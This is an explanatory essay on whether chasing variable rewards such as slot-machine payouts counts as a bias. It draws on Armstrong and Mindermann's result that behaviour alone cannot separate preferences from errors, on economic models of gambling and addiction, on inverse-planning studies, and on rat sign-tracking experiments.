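# Whether calling the pursuit of variable rewards a bias requires normative assumptions

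## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors

A variable-reward schedule is a rule under which a reward follows an action or a cue only some of the time, and unpredictably. Slot machines, sports bets and phone apps that only sometimes have a new message all work this way. People often pursue such rewards for far longer than seems good for them, and this behaviour is commonly called a bias. Calling it a bias does more than describe how much someone plays. It implies that the person is falling short of something, which raises the question of what they were after.

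A woman sits down at a slot machine after work with 100 dollars and bets a dollar at a time. The machine pays out now and then, but she bets the winnings too, and by ten o'clock the money is gone. On Friday she comes back and does the same. She may want to come out ahead and misjudge her chances, or she may enjoy the evening and pay for it as other people pay for a concert. Someone could develop either explanation in enough detail to predict every press of the button, so her behaviour alone cannot show which is right.

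A few terms help distinguish the two explanations. A *reward function* describes what a person values by giving a numerical score to each thing she might do in each situation. ("Reward" alone means the money, food or message that somebody receives.) A *planner* is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into behaviour, and it includes her false beliefs and lapses of control. Her *policy* is what she does in every situation. A *decomposition* is a planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy. A *bias* is a systematic gap between what she does and what would best serve her reward function. On the first explanation, her reward function scores money and her planner is faulty, while on the second, her reward function scores the play itself and her planner works correctly.

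Psychologists use *wanting*, or incentive salience, to mean the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on attention and action. This pull differs from a considered desire. *Liking* is the pleasure a person feels when the reward arrives.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

The difficulty can be stated precisely using inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent values from what it does. Most methods assume that the agent chooses well, or errs only at random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without that assumption.

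The world in their set-up has a list of situations, a finite list of actions, and probabilities that each action will lead from one situation to another. For the woman at the machine, a situation might consist of the hour, her remaining money and the outcome of the last spin. It can also include her whole history, so the set-up covers a player who reacts to a losing streak. A reward function R gives each combination of situation and action a number between −1 and 1. A policy π names one action for each situation. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy. The pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π, that is, if a person with those values and that way of pursuing them would act exactly as she does.

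Unlike any real observer, the observer in this set-up knows the gambler's entire policy. He knows what she would do if the casino posted the odds above the machine, if she had lost her job that morning, or if the machine stopped paying altogether. Watching her for longer would therefore not help him work out anything he still doesn't know.

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π for every reward function, so that p(R) = π. The second half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function. Her evening at the machine is therefore compatible with a love of money, a hatred of money, a love of the flashing lights or complete indifference, given a suitable planner in each case.

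Armstrong and Mindermann call this short proof trivial, but it shows which premise is missing. To calculate how probable her behaviour is if she values money, one multiplies the probability of the behaviour given money and a particular planner by the probability of that planner, then adds up the results for all planners. Without some assumption about which planners people are likely to have, this sum cannot be calculated, and the behaviour is not evidence for or against any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a case of David Hume's point that one cannot derive a statement about what ought to be from statements about what is without an extra premise.

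Economists have long faced a milder ambiguity, which remains even if people choose rationally given their beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods that recover preferences from choices under that assumption. By the paper's count of unknowns, if a person faces ten situations with two actions in each, her choices supply ten independent numbers, but describing her preferences, beliefs and discounting of the future takes 211. A reward function that scores each action by the logarithm of how often she takes it always fits her choices perfectly.

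An observer can resolve this milder ambiguity by watching the agent in two environments that work differently enough. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that this makes the agent's preferences identifiable up to a constant. The method depends on the agent being rational. If the agent's rationality is in doubt, a second environment only shows the observer more of its policy, and the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up already knows the whole policy.

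Asking the woman does not get round the problem either, at least not directly. If she says on Saturday that she wishes she had stayed at home, that sentence is one more thing she does. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, makes this point about the whole written record of psychology and fiction, and about the policies of all human beings taken together. An observer can always treat the words as acts that serve some purpose, in the way that most people treat a politician's promises. To take them as reports he needs a premise about when people mean what they say. (Gamblers who bar themselves from casinos are the natural place to look for such a premise.)

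### Why simplicity does not help

Most of the decompositions that the theorem allows are absurd, but when several hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Infinitely many curves pass through a given set of points, for example, yet the points are still informative. If the sensible account of the woman were also the simplest, the theorem would have little practical importance.

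Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that simplicity does not identify the sensible account. They start with three decompositions they call degenerate, each of which fits any policy.

- An indifferent planner with a zero reward function. The planner puts out the woman's policy whatever it receives, and the reward function scores everything at 0. She cares about nothing and presses the button anyway.
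- A greedy planner with a reward function for whatever she does. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate score, and the reward function gives 1 to the action she in fact takes and 0 to all others. She is flawlessly rational, and at every moment what she values is exactly what she is doing.
- The double negative of the greedy pair. The planner picks the action with the lowest score, and the reward function gives −1 to the action she takes and 0 to all others. She loathes every press and unfailingly chooses what she loathes.

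To compare the simplicity of these pairs with that of other accounts, the paper uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. The simplest decomposition that fits the woman's policy, whatever it may be, becomes a program for her policy with one short extra instruction, "run this planner on this reward function". Another short instruction, such as "ignore the input and output this policy" or "score 1 if the action matches this policy", turns that program into a degenerate pair. Each of the three pairs is therefore at most a few instructions longer than the simplest decomposition, so a search by simplicity alone cannot rank them far down the list.

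Excluding these three by name would not be enough, because sensible decompositions also have absurd counterparts that fit the same behaviour. For any planner p, define its negative as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. The negative of p, applied to −R, then gives exactly what p gives when applied to R. Suppose the correct account of the woman is that she values money and overrates her chances. The negated account says that she values losing money and pursues that aim with the same mistakes reversed, and it fits every press of the button equally well. Her friends would find this account ridiculous, but they cannot reject it for being more complicated, since as a program it is only about two minus signs longer.

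People have proposed other measures of simplicity, such as counting a program's running time as well as its length. This would penalise the greedy pair, which consults the whole policy once for each action it considers. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this measure still does not exclude the indifferent pair, and that it does not exclude the other two either if a planner may take a short cut by reading the program that computes the reward function. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function does not exclude a reward function of zero, and a greedy planner remains possible if only the planner's complexity is limited. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but one could split the situations into two groups, treat the woman as indifferent in the first and greedy in the second, and so divide the complexity in any proportion.

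### Proof and conjecture

The theorem that any reward function fits any policy is proved without conditions, but the simplicity results need one, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. One could design a language in which the sensible decomposition of the woman's behaviour is the single character "0" and every rival runs to millions of characters. The paper excludes such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, which it defines using a constant c. Each of the operations described above (apply a planner, put a minus sign in front, wrap up a policy) must add at most c to the length of a program. In such a language, the degenerate pairs are provably within c of the minimum length. How small c must be for a language to count as reasonable is a matter of judgement, and what makes a language reasonable is an old open problem in the theory of complexity. The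 condition seems mild for ordinary programming languages, where picking the highest score takes a loop and a comparison.

 In languages of that kind, in other words, the condition is a mild one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible decomposition is *more* complex than the degenerate ones. They cannot prove it, because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible"; they use the word for whatever agrees with human judgements about rationality. They give three reasons for the conjecture. First, those judgements are very detailed. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they were willing to pay for goods. A full account would have to say how large this effect is for each person and each good, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between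 people and within one person. In a study by Slovic and Tversky, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A decomposition therefore contains information about whoever drew it up as well as about the woman. Third, people have looked for a simple method of decomposition for a very long time and have not found one.

These reasons show that the sensible decomposition is complex, but not that it is more complex than the woman's policy, which is also complex because a brain produces it. The shortest program for her policy may compute it from her real values and failings. In that case, the sensible decomposition would be about as short as any, and the degenerate pairs, which contain the policy, would be slightly longer. Nobody has ruled this out. Even so, simplicity would be a poor basis for deciding what somebody values, because the upside-down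 account would be only a couple of symbols longer than the sensible one, and a change of programming language could reverse that difference.

The paper's referees raised the same concern. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), put the referees' reports on the submitted version online (NeurIPS, 2018). One referee called the assumption of extra complexity strong and unjustified, but increased the score after reading the reply. The same referee thought the real novelty was the simplicity result, because Everitt and colleagues had already proved a very similar impossibility theorem in 2017. Another complained that the paper made strong claims about human beings without observing any. This is a fair objection to the conjecture, but not to the theorem, which needs no data.

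### Bias as lost value

Within this framework a bias has a size. Fix a reward function R. Work out the total R that the person can expect under the best possible policy, then the total she can expect under the policy she actually follows, and subtract:

regret = (expected total of R under the best policy) − (expected total of R under her policy)

"Regret" is a technical term here, not an emotion. One can calculate it from any starting situation, so it shows where a person goes wrong as well as by how much. For a single misjudgement, such as the effect of the social security digits, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest comparing the person's policy with one that differs only in getting that decision right.

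The same behaviour can carry different amounts of regret, depending on what R counts. Suppose, with invented figures, that the machine returns 90 cents of each dollar on average, that the woman plays 1,000 one-dollar spins in an evening, and that her only alternative is to go home. If R counts only money, she can expect to lose 100 dollars by staying and nothing by leaving, so her regret is 100 dollars. If R also counts her enjoyment, at 15 cents a spin, staying is worth 150 dollars of enjoyment less 100 dollars of losses, a gain of 50 dollars. Her regret is then zero, and going home would have been the mistake.

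Under two of the degenerate pairs, the indifferent and the greedy, her regret is zero everywhere. Under a third, the double negative, she loses one unit at every step, which is the worst any policy could do. So the question of how biased she is has no answer until somebody fixes a reward function.

The choice matters to anyone who wants to act on her behalf. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues says that whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function makes his regret at least half of the largest regret possible. The reason is a symmetry. Take the reward function for which the gap between the best and the worst policy is widest, and take its negative. What a policy gains on one it loses on the other, so its two regrets add up to exactly that widest gap, and at least one of them must be half of it or more. A friend who drags the woman away from the machine does well by her if she values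 money. If she values the play, he has spoiled her evening. (Armstrong and Mindermann use the same quantity to define manipulation, which becomes relevant when a company designs the machine.)

### Normative assumptions

People regularly judge each other irrational, and they often agree on these judgments. Since the theorem applies to human observers as well as computers, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share premises they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about the reward function or the planner that observation cannot establish and that favour some decompositions over others that fit the behaviour equally well. They write that such assumptions "encode beliefs about which reward functions are more likely" and about what counts as approximately rational.

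Calling the slot-machine player's behaviour a preference requires a premise from outside the data, just as calling it a bias does. Economists who follow Paul Samuelson's idea of revealed preference infer that she prefers to press the button because she presses it. This assumes that she plans rationally, which her behaviour alone cannot show. As Armstrong and Mindermann remark, a person can fail to reach a goal she could have reached without having wanted to fail. A weaker assumption, popular in machine learning, is that people make random mistakes but choose better options more often. It works well for occasional mistakes but badly for repeated ones. Because 1,000 presses are far too many to be random mistakes, a model built on this assumption would count them as evidence that she values pressing.

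The premise can be simple even if the values it picks out are complex. Suppose an agent's program has two clearly separate parts, one that scores outcomes and one that uses the scores to choose actions. The instruction "find the scoring part and call it the reward function" takes a few lines, however long the scoring part is. Human brains are not so neatly divided, and evidence about brain mechanisms has its own problems, as near-misses on slot machines illustrate. For people, Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples are enough: this effect is a bias, people are at least weakly rational, people often overlook options they have never seen. A learning system could then begin to treat psychology papers and novels as evidence about preferences, not just as more behaviour. In his pessimistic scenario, the examples do not carry over because preferences and biases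 are too tangled. For example, he describes the influence of an irrelevant number on a price as formally very close to a taste.

The term "normative assumption" can mean an assumption that cannot be deduced from behaviour, or an evaluative assumption about what is good for someone or how she ought to choose. Armstrong and Mindermann's definition requires only the first, although the word "normative" suggests the second. One can object that many of the premises people use are ordinary empirical hypotheses with no value judgement in them.

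Rawat and Rust describe an example from professional tennis. Anderson and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how players believe the direction of their serves affects their chance of winning the game. The researchers could not infer these beliefs from the choices of direction alone. They were able to recover them by assuming that a server scores 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and by restricting the form the beliefs could take. The assumption about winning does not follow from the serves, so it is normative in the first sense. It is a very plausible claim about what these players are trying to do, not a judgement on whether winning at tennis is worthwhile.

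The objection is strong for tennis, where the rules, the prize money and the players' own accounts all point to the same goal, which hardly anyone would dispute. It is harder to apply to the woman at the slot machine. "She is trying to win money" also looks like a factual claim, but she may instead be trying to enjoy herself, or to do both, or she may want on Friday what she disowns on Saturday. Deciding which aim counts may take a judgement about her good as well as a fact about her mind. Whether it does is likely to depend on the kind of premise involved: that her beliefs are false, that a certain brain mechanism drives her, that she gets no pleasure from playing, that she would disown the habit on reflection, or that somebody designed the machine to keep her there. Gambling, animal experiments, social media and a recent jury verdict test each of these premises.

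## One slot-machine player and the explanations that fit

Even sensible explanations of a gambler's behaviour can differ on whether she gains or loses by playing. In a hypothetical example, three people play a slot machine that takes a dollar for each spin and pays back 92 cents on average, so they lose an average of 8 cents per spin.

- A knows what the machine pays. Each spin gives her 15 cents' worth of enjoyment.
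- B gets no enjoyment from playing and wants only money. He believes that the machine pays 13 cents more per spin than it does.
- C knows what the machine pays. She gets 2 cents' worth of enjoyment from a spin, and the flashing lights add a pull that moves her hand as strongly as another 11 cents' worth of enjoyment would. She gets no benefit from the pull.

Each of them presses the button if the motives for another spin outweigh its cost, and otherwise goes home. A gets 15 cents of enjoyment from a spin and loses 8 cents on average, which leaves 7 cents in favour of playing. B expects 105 cents back for his dollar, which leaves 5. C gets 2 cents of enjoyment and feels a pull worth 11, which also leaves 5 after the 8 cents of losses. All three play. The casino then lowers the payback to 88 cents and later to 84. The players notice each change, though B still adds 13 cents to the true figure.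 All three still play at 88 cents but go home at 84.

| Cents per spin | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Overestimate of the payback | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Pull of the lights | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Net motive to play at 92 cents | +7 | +5 | +5 |
| Net motive to play at 88 cents | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Net motive to play at 84 cents | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| True gain or loss at 92 cents | +7 | −8 | −6 |
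| True gain or loss over 600 spins | +$42 | −$48 | −$36 |

The last two rows count only money and enjoyment, because B gains nothing from his mistake and C gains nothing from the pull. On average, each player loses 48 dollars to the casino over 600 spins. In return, A gets an evening worth 90 dollars to her, B gets nothing, and C gets 12 dollars' worth of fun. Records of their button presses would be identical, yet removing the machine would harm A and help B and C. If half the customers were like A, a quarter like B and a quarter like C, removing it would do exactly as much harm as good.

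The reason is easier to see in symbols. Write *e* for a player's enjoyment, *b* for the overestimate and *w* for the pull, all in cents per spin. The player presses the button when

payback + *e* + *b* + *w* > 100,

but the true gain from a spin is

payback + *e* − 100.

Changing the payback can reveal only the sum *e* + *b* + *w*, but the verdict depends on *e* alone. A player who plays at 88 cents and stops at 84 has a sum between 12 and 16. A payback of 86 cents would separate A, whose sum is 15, from B and C, whose sums are both 13, but only because this example happens to give A a different sum. A player with 13 cents of enjoyment and no other motive would make the same choices as B and C at every payback the casino could set.

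The stranger explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe also fit the record. A player who cares about nothing neither gains nor loses by playing, and a version of A whose values and planner are both reversed loses the equivalent of 42 dollars over the 600 spins.

### Three ways to tell the players apart

The players would react differently to changes other than a change in the payback. Suppose the casino puts up a sign with the true figure, 92 cents. If B believes it, he now expects to lose 8 cents a spin and leaves, while A and C, who already knew, keep playing. If the sign changes only beliefs, an observer can conclude that a player who leaves had been staying because of a false belief. But part of A's enjoyment, worth 15 cents a spin, may come from daydreaming about a win. If the sign reduces that enjoyment by more than 7 cents, she leaves too, although she had made no mistake.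 B may decide that the figure describes unluckier people than himself, and stay. Asking players what they expect to win, as studies of sports bettors do, both before and after the sign goes up would reduce the doubt if the players answer sincerely.

A version of A might enjoy daydreaming about a win only as long as she overestimates her chances. Her enjoyment would be real, but it would depend on an error. The sign would make her beliefs more accurate and her evening less enjoyable, and it is not obvious that she would be better off.

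If the lights are switched off, C goes home, because 2 cents of enjoyment do not cover 8 cents of losses. B stays for the money he expects to win. A stays only if the lights contributed less than 7 cents of her enjoyment. If they contributed 10, she leaves too, and an observer cannot tell whether switching off the lights ended a player's compulsion or removed something the player enjoyed. To treat the result as evidence that the lights drew players in without benefiting them, the observer has to assume that the lights are not part of the enjoyment, which is where A and C differ. Near-misses matter to this debate because researchers have measured how they feel separately from how much they prompt people to play.

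The casino could also let people set a binding limit in the morning on how many spins they may play that evening. Away from the lights, C works out that each spin will leave her 6 cents worse off, so she sets her limit at zero. A declines because a limit would cost her 7 cents for every spin it prevented, and B declines because he believes he earns 5 cents a spin. The offer therefore distinguishes C from the others, but only if she foresees the pull of the machine. If she expects to walk past it without trouble, she sees no need for a limit and also declines. Conversely, A might accept a limit to reassure her husband.

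Even when C accepts the limit, her decision in the morning conflicts with what she does in the evening, and both are her own acts. Treating the limit as evidence of a bias means taking the morning decision as the better guide to her values. Most people would probably do so here, because C can give a reason in the morning (the game costs more than it is worth to her) and has none in the evening, but this is still a premise about which of her choices should count. The same premise matters when interpreting how people respond to researchers' offers of limits on social media.

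### The utility of gambling

The most favourable account of gamblers in general is that they are like A, or at least know what they are doing. Economists reached this account by asking why the same people gamble and buy insurance, paying to take on one risk and to get rid of another. According to Pryor's *The Friedman-Savage Utility Function in Cross-cultural Perspective*, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage wanted to explain in 1948 why people who would not bet on a coin toss take part in lotteries, and why gamblers insure themselves.

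Friedman and Savage used a utility function for wealth, a curve showing how much each level of wealth is worth to a person. If each extra dollar is worth less than the last, the curve is concave, and the person turns down even fair bets and buys insurance. If each extra dollar is worth more than the last, the curve is convex, and the person seeks risk. *Something for Nothing A Model of Gambling Behavior* (2012) describes their solution as a curve that is concave in general but convex over some stretch. A person whose wealth is just below that stretch can sensibly insure her house and still pay for a chance of a large win.

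A hypothetical lottery ticket costs a dollar and gives a one in 20,000 chance of winning 10,000 dollars, so it returns 50 cents on average. Buying it is reasonable if the prize is worth more than 20,000 times as much to the player as the dollar she gives up, perhaps because it would let her start a business. In that case she wants money, knows the odds and makes no mistake. This explanation fits lotteries better than an evening of 600 one-dollar spins. The casino keeps an average of 8 cents per spin, so someone who only wanted a chance at a life-changing sum would do better with a few bets at long odds.

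Conlisk (1993), in *The Utility of Gambling*, added a tiny utility for the enjoyment of gambling to the standard model of a person who dislikes risk. He showed that the result can explain small bets, lotteries with large prizes and some puzzling risk-seeking in experiments, while still explaining why the same person buys insurance and spreads her investments. A tiny utility can be enough because a concave utility curve is almost straight over a few dollars. A person who dislikes risk therefore hardly minds a small fair bet, and a little pleasure is enough to make her take it, but the same pleasure is negligible when her house is at stake. On a machine that keeps 8 cents of every dollar bet, however, the pleasure has to be worth at least 8 cents per dollar.

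Accounts of this kind treat gambling like any other entertainment. Harry Markowitz objected in 1952 that if people pay for the fun of playing, they should play for the smallest stakes available, and millionaires should play poker for pennies. Suppose a penny machine with the same lights and odds stands next to A's dollar machine. A penny spin costs her less than a tenth of a cent on average, so if she enjoys it equally, she gains almost 15 cents from each spin there, against 7 at the dollar machine. If she stays at the dollar machine, either the size of the stake is part of the fun or she is not playing for fun. The first possibility is quite plausible, since a bet may not be exciting unless losing it would hurt. But then we cannot infer her motive from her choice of machine without a further assumption about what makes gambling enjoyable.

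Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004), in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, put the objection in general form. In the usual way of writing the theory, a person prefers a sure outcome *x* to a gamble *P* when

*W*(*x*) ≥ *W*(*P*) − *C*(*x*, *P*).

Here *W* is the value that an ordinary theory of choice assigns, and *C* is the cost of gambling, which is negative for people who like it. For A, *x* is the dollar in her purse, worth 100, and *P* is a spin, worth 92. With *C* at −15, the right-hand side comes to 107, and she plays. But nothing in the formula limits *C*. An economist who has already seen a person's choices can reproduce them by picking a value of *C* for each pair of options, even if the person prefers one option to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. Diecidue and colleagues quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who complained in 1967 that the approach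 "does not yield testable predictions". The greedy planner of the previous section also credits people with whatever values their actions require.

Restricting *C* makes the theory testable but creates a problem. In the version that Diecidue and colleagues develop, *C* depends only on the sure outcome, and people compare gambles with each other in the standard way. They prove that any such utility of gambling almost unavoidably violates stochastic dominance, the rule that replacing an outcome with a better one cannot make an option less attractive. For example, a machine might take A's dollar and return either 98 cents or a dollar, with equal chances. The average return is 99 cents, and if any gamble is worth an extra 15 cents to A, she values this one at 114 cents. She will therefore give up a sure dollar for a machine that can never return more than a dollar. Replacing the 98 cents with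 a dollar would make the machine less attractive to her, because it would remove the risk.

A defender can answer that A gets 99 cents and some entertainment for her dollar, so she isn't being irrational. This is a good answer for A, because the example stipulates that she enjoys the gamble. Diecidue and colleagues similarly allow that their model can describe a rational person if *C* stands for a real cost, such as the cost of drawing up a contract. For an actual gambler, however, the answer requires evidence that she enjoys gambling, and her choice of the gamble isn't evidence of this, because player C would choose it too.

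Early attempts at measurement had the same limitation. *A Model for the Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling* (Royden, Suppes and Walsh, 1959) described an experiment. The commentary on it explains that economists call a person a "risk-lover" if, given two investments with the same average return, she prefers the one whose returns vary more. This definition describes a pattern of choice, which might come from enjoying risk or from feeling drawn to it.

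In 1890 Alfred Marshall did not deny that gambling gives pleasure, but he called such pleasures "impure" because, in his experience, they tended to produce a restless character unsuited to steady work. On his view, even A might be making a mistake, because she would be counting a real 15 cents but leaving out the habit's effect on the rest of her life.

### Rational addiction

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy took up that long-run harm in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), and argued that even a harmful habit can be the result of a sensible plan. In their model, past use accumulates in a stock, which grows when a person indulges and shrinks when she abstains. In its simplest form, with *c* for this period's use, *S* for the stock and *δ* for the share of it that fades in each period,

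next period's *S* = (1 − *δ*) × *S* + *c*.

A larger stock makes the person worse off overall, but it also increases the value of another dose to her. She foresees both effects and chooses the path with the highest total satisfaction over her life, giving less weight to later years. She may still develop a strong habit and be unhappy if her circumstances made the alternatives worse.

This account changes the verdict on C. Suppose her 11 cents of pull are relief from a craving built up by past evenings at the machine. Relief is a benefit, so a spin tonight leaves her 5 cents better off than going home with the craving. Whether gambling has been good for her then depends on her whole history, especially on whether she knew what she was starting. Unlike an explanation based on mere habit, the theory predicts that a person will look ahead and cut down today if she learns that the price will rise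 next year.

Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi gave the main reply in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001). They found signs that smokers react to tax rises that have been announced but have not yet taken effect, as Becker and Murphy's theory predicts. They then showed that smokers could behave the same way if they look ahead but put too much weight on the present each time they choose, and so keep postponing an attempt to quit that they want to make. The two models make very similar predictions about sales, but they justify different taxes. The state has reason to tax smokers who follow a consistent plan only for the harm they do to others, whereas a much higher tax can be in the interest of smokers who keep overruling their own plans. Evidence that smokers look ahead therefore counts against the view that they ignore the future, but it does not show that they are rational.

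### Inferring biases and preferences together

Computer scientists have built methods that estimate a person's values and her errors from the same behaviour. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) worried that a model which treats all errors as random would wrongly estimate the preferences of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. They modelled false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience in which the value of a reward is divided by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* the strength of the impatience. With *k* at 1 and the delay in days, a person prefers 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow (discounted values of 100 and 55), but prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30 (3.44 and 3.23). On the thirtieth day, she switches to preferring the 100 dollars.

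Their agents walk around a small map looking for a meal. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which takes her past a doughnut shop, where she gives in. She is "Naive", meaning that she does not foresee her change of mind. Beth has similar tastes but is "Sophisticated" and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. If C declines a limit because she does not expect the lights to tempt her, she resembles Alice, and if she accepts one, she resembles Beth.

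Evans and colleagues work backwards from an agent's route to its tastes, beliefs, type (consistent, Naive or Sophisticated), strength of impatience and randomness of choice. They give every value within fixed limits the same initial probability, then calculate how probable each possible agent is given the route. In one example, an agent eats doughnuts on two trips out of three and goes to the café on the other. A model without impatience implies that the agent prefers doughnuts, but the fuller model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café.

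The method can reach such a number only because its list of possible agents is short. The list leaves out an agent who wants to avoid the café but always does the opposite of what it wants, and an agent who wants nothing. Even so, several explanations often remain. Beth's detour also fits an agent who was heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it had closed, and Evans and colleagues report such alternatives. They also showed 120 people earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then asked them to rate explanations for routes like Alice's and Beth's. Temptation got the highest ratings. This is good evidence that the method's inferences resemble people's, but it doesn't show that people are right, because they presumably rule out the same strange agents without noticing.

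Applying the idea to the slot machine, again with invented numbers, shows how much the list of explanations can determine the conclusion. Suppose an investigator allows for enjoyment and overestimates, treats every value of each from 0 to 20 cents as equally likely, and leaves out pull. She sees B play at 92 and 88 cents and stop at 84, and infers that his enjoyment and overestimate add up to between 12 and 16 cents. Playing at 92 cents is good for him if his enjoyment exceeds 8 cents, which has a probability of 3 in 7, or about 43 per cent. If she then tries every possible payback, she learns that the sum is exactly 13 cents. The probability becomes 5 in 13, or about 38 per cent, and no further observation of this kind will change it. If she had assumed at the start that nobody overestimates the payback by more than 5 cents, she would have become certain that B benefits, whereas assuming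 that nobody gets more than 8 cents of enjoyment from a spin would have made her certain that he does not. In each case she would reach the same conclusion about C, even though his main motive is missing from the list.

More recent methods handle richer behaviour but still need such a list. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, inferred what drivers fail to notice, such as ice on the road. They took the drivers' reward function as known and specified the possible biases of attention beforehand. The drivers were simulated, so they could check each estimate against the true bias. In a driving simulator with real traffic scenes, about 12 minutes of driving per driver was enough to recover the biases. At the slot machine, the same approach would assume that everyone plays for money and measure how badly each player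 misjudges the odds. That would work well for B, but it would count A's enjoyment as a misjudgement.

Banerjee and colleagues also ran a test that supports such methods. They tried to explain the behaviour of a driver who tended to overlook ice by assuming instead that the driver had perfect attention and a hidden liking for ice. Even the best version of this explanation predicted much noisier driving than the real driver's, and it predicted visits to only one of two ice patches that the real driver crossed about equally often. The theorem guarantees that some reward function and planner will always fit, but not that one from a short list will, so investigators who commit to a list can learn from behaviour that nothing on it is right.

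Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, went further by using human participants. They used data from 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 driving on a simulated highway to infer both a reward function and how far ahead a person plans at each moment. They assumed that each person has one reward function and looks ahead by some mixture of four time horizons fixed in advance, which ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds on the highway. The standard method, which assumes unlimited foresight, predicted 55 per cent of the pedestrians' actions and 63 per cent of the drivers'. The new method predicted 65 and 72 per cent.

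Better prediction is a reason to prefer one item on a list to another, but it is weaker evidence about what people value. In the same comparison, a program that learned to copy the participants, with no reward function, did best, at 69 and 79 per cent. Kim and colleagues therefore also looked for evidence outside the behaviour. More anxious pedestrians, for example, varied their planning distance less, but the link was modest and no longer statistically significant after an adjustment for how well people scored. The rewards the method inferred agreed fairly closely with those from the standard method (correlations of about 0.75 and 0.86), so the choice between these two planners did not drastically change the estimated values. But both planners assume that the person is pursuing what she values, and neither includes a pull like C's.

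### What more data can settle

Some questions about the three players can be answered without separating their motives. A casino that wants to know whether customers will stay if it lowers the payback needs only the combined effect of their motives, which it can learn by trying a lower payback. Rawat and Rust point to work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues showing that some predictions of this sort hold even when the data don't determine preferences and beliefs. Other predictions do not hold in that case. Knowing the combined effect doesn't tell the casino who will leave when the lights go out, or whether the customers are better off for staying.

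To answer those questions, economists usually add assumptions that they rarely test. One, called "rational expectations", is that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. It rules out B without any evidence about his beliefs and attributes 13 cents of enjoyment to him instead. Another assumption fixes the value of one option in every situation, as the example did by counting going home as zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if this value is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. The rational-addiction account of C lowers the value of going home to minus 11 cents for every spin she forgoes, because she would have a craving there. Playing then counts as a gain of 5 cents rather than a loss of 6, although her behaviour is the same.

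Other kinds of data can test such assumptions. An investigator can ask B what he expects to win, ask C how she feels at home, and compare A's mood with the lights on and off. Each measurement relies on an assumption of its own, but several imperfect measurements that agree can be strong evidence.

Suppose they all agree, and everyone accepts the numbers in the table. Little more is needed to call B's behaviour a bias, since he plays for money, playing loses him money, and he would stop if he knew that. Someone could accept every number for C and still say that the 11 cents reflect a preference, because she acts on them as reliably as A acts on her enjoyment. Anyone who disagrees must explain why being drawn to something without enjoying it should not count among her values, or why her judgement in the morning should override what she does at night.

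## Animals that respond more to uncertain food

The hypothetical Player C feels a pull towards the slot machine that does her no good. Psychologists have measured a similar pull in rats, using a procedure in which responding to a cue gains the rat nothing.

### The lever and the dish

In a procedure called autoshaping, a metal lever slides into a rat's chamber for a few seconds and retracts, and then food drops into a dish a little way off. The food arrives whatever the rat does. Some rats go to the dish while the lever is out, which is called *goal-tracking*. Others sniff, press or gnaw the lever until it retracts and only then fetch the food, which is called *sign-tracking*. According to a review by Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026), *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, both kinds of rat learn roughly equally well that food follows the lever.

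Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, ran a typical version with 48 rats. The lever came out for eight seconds with a flashing light above it, followed by a drop of sugar water, 25 times a session and about a minute apart. Each rat's score, the average of three comparisons, ran from −1 (dish only) to +1 (lever only). Suppose a rat touches the lever on 80 per cent of trials and the dish on 40 per cent, which gives a difference of 0.4. It touches the lever 30 times in all and the dish 10 times, which gives (30 − 10)/40, or 0.5. It reaches the lever two seconds before the dish, which gives 0.25 when divided by the eight seconds available. These average to a score of about 0.38.

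In Morrison and colleagues' experiment, the median score was −0.466, and every rat visited the dish to some degree. They called the upper half "sign trackers", although other laboratories might have classed some of those rats as goal-trackers. In *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*, Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012) pooled data from 1,878 rats and also found considerable variation. Bode, Krasniqi and colleagues (2026) stress in *When cues take the wheel* that the scores form a continuum and that each laboratory chooses its own cut-offs. "Sign-tracker" therefore refers to a range of scores rather than a natural type of rat.

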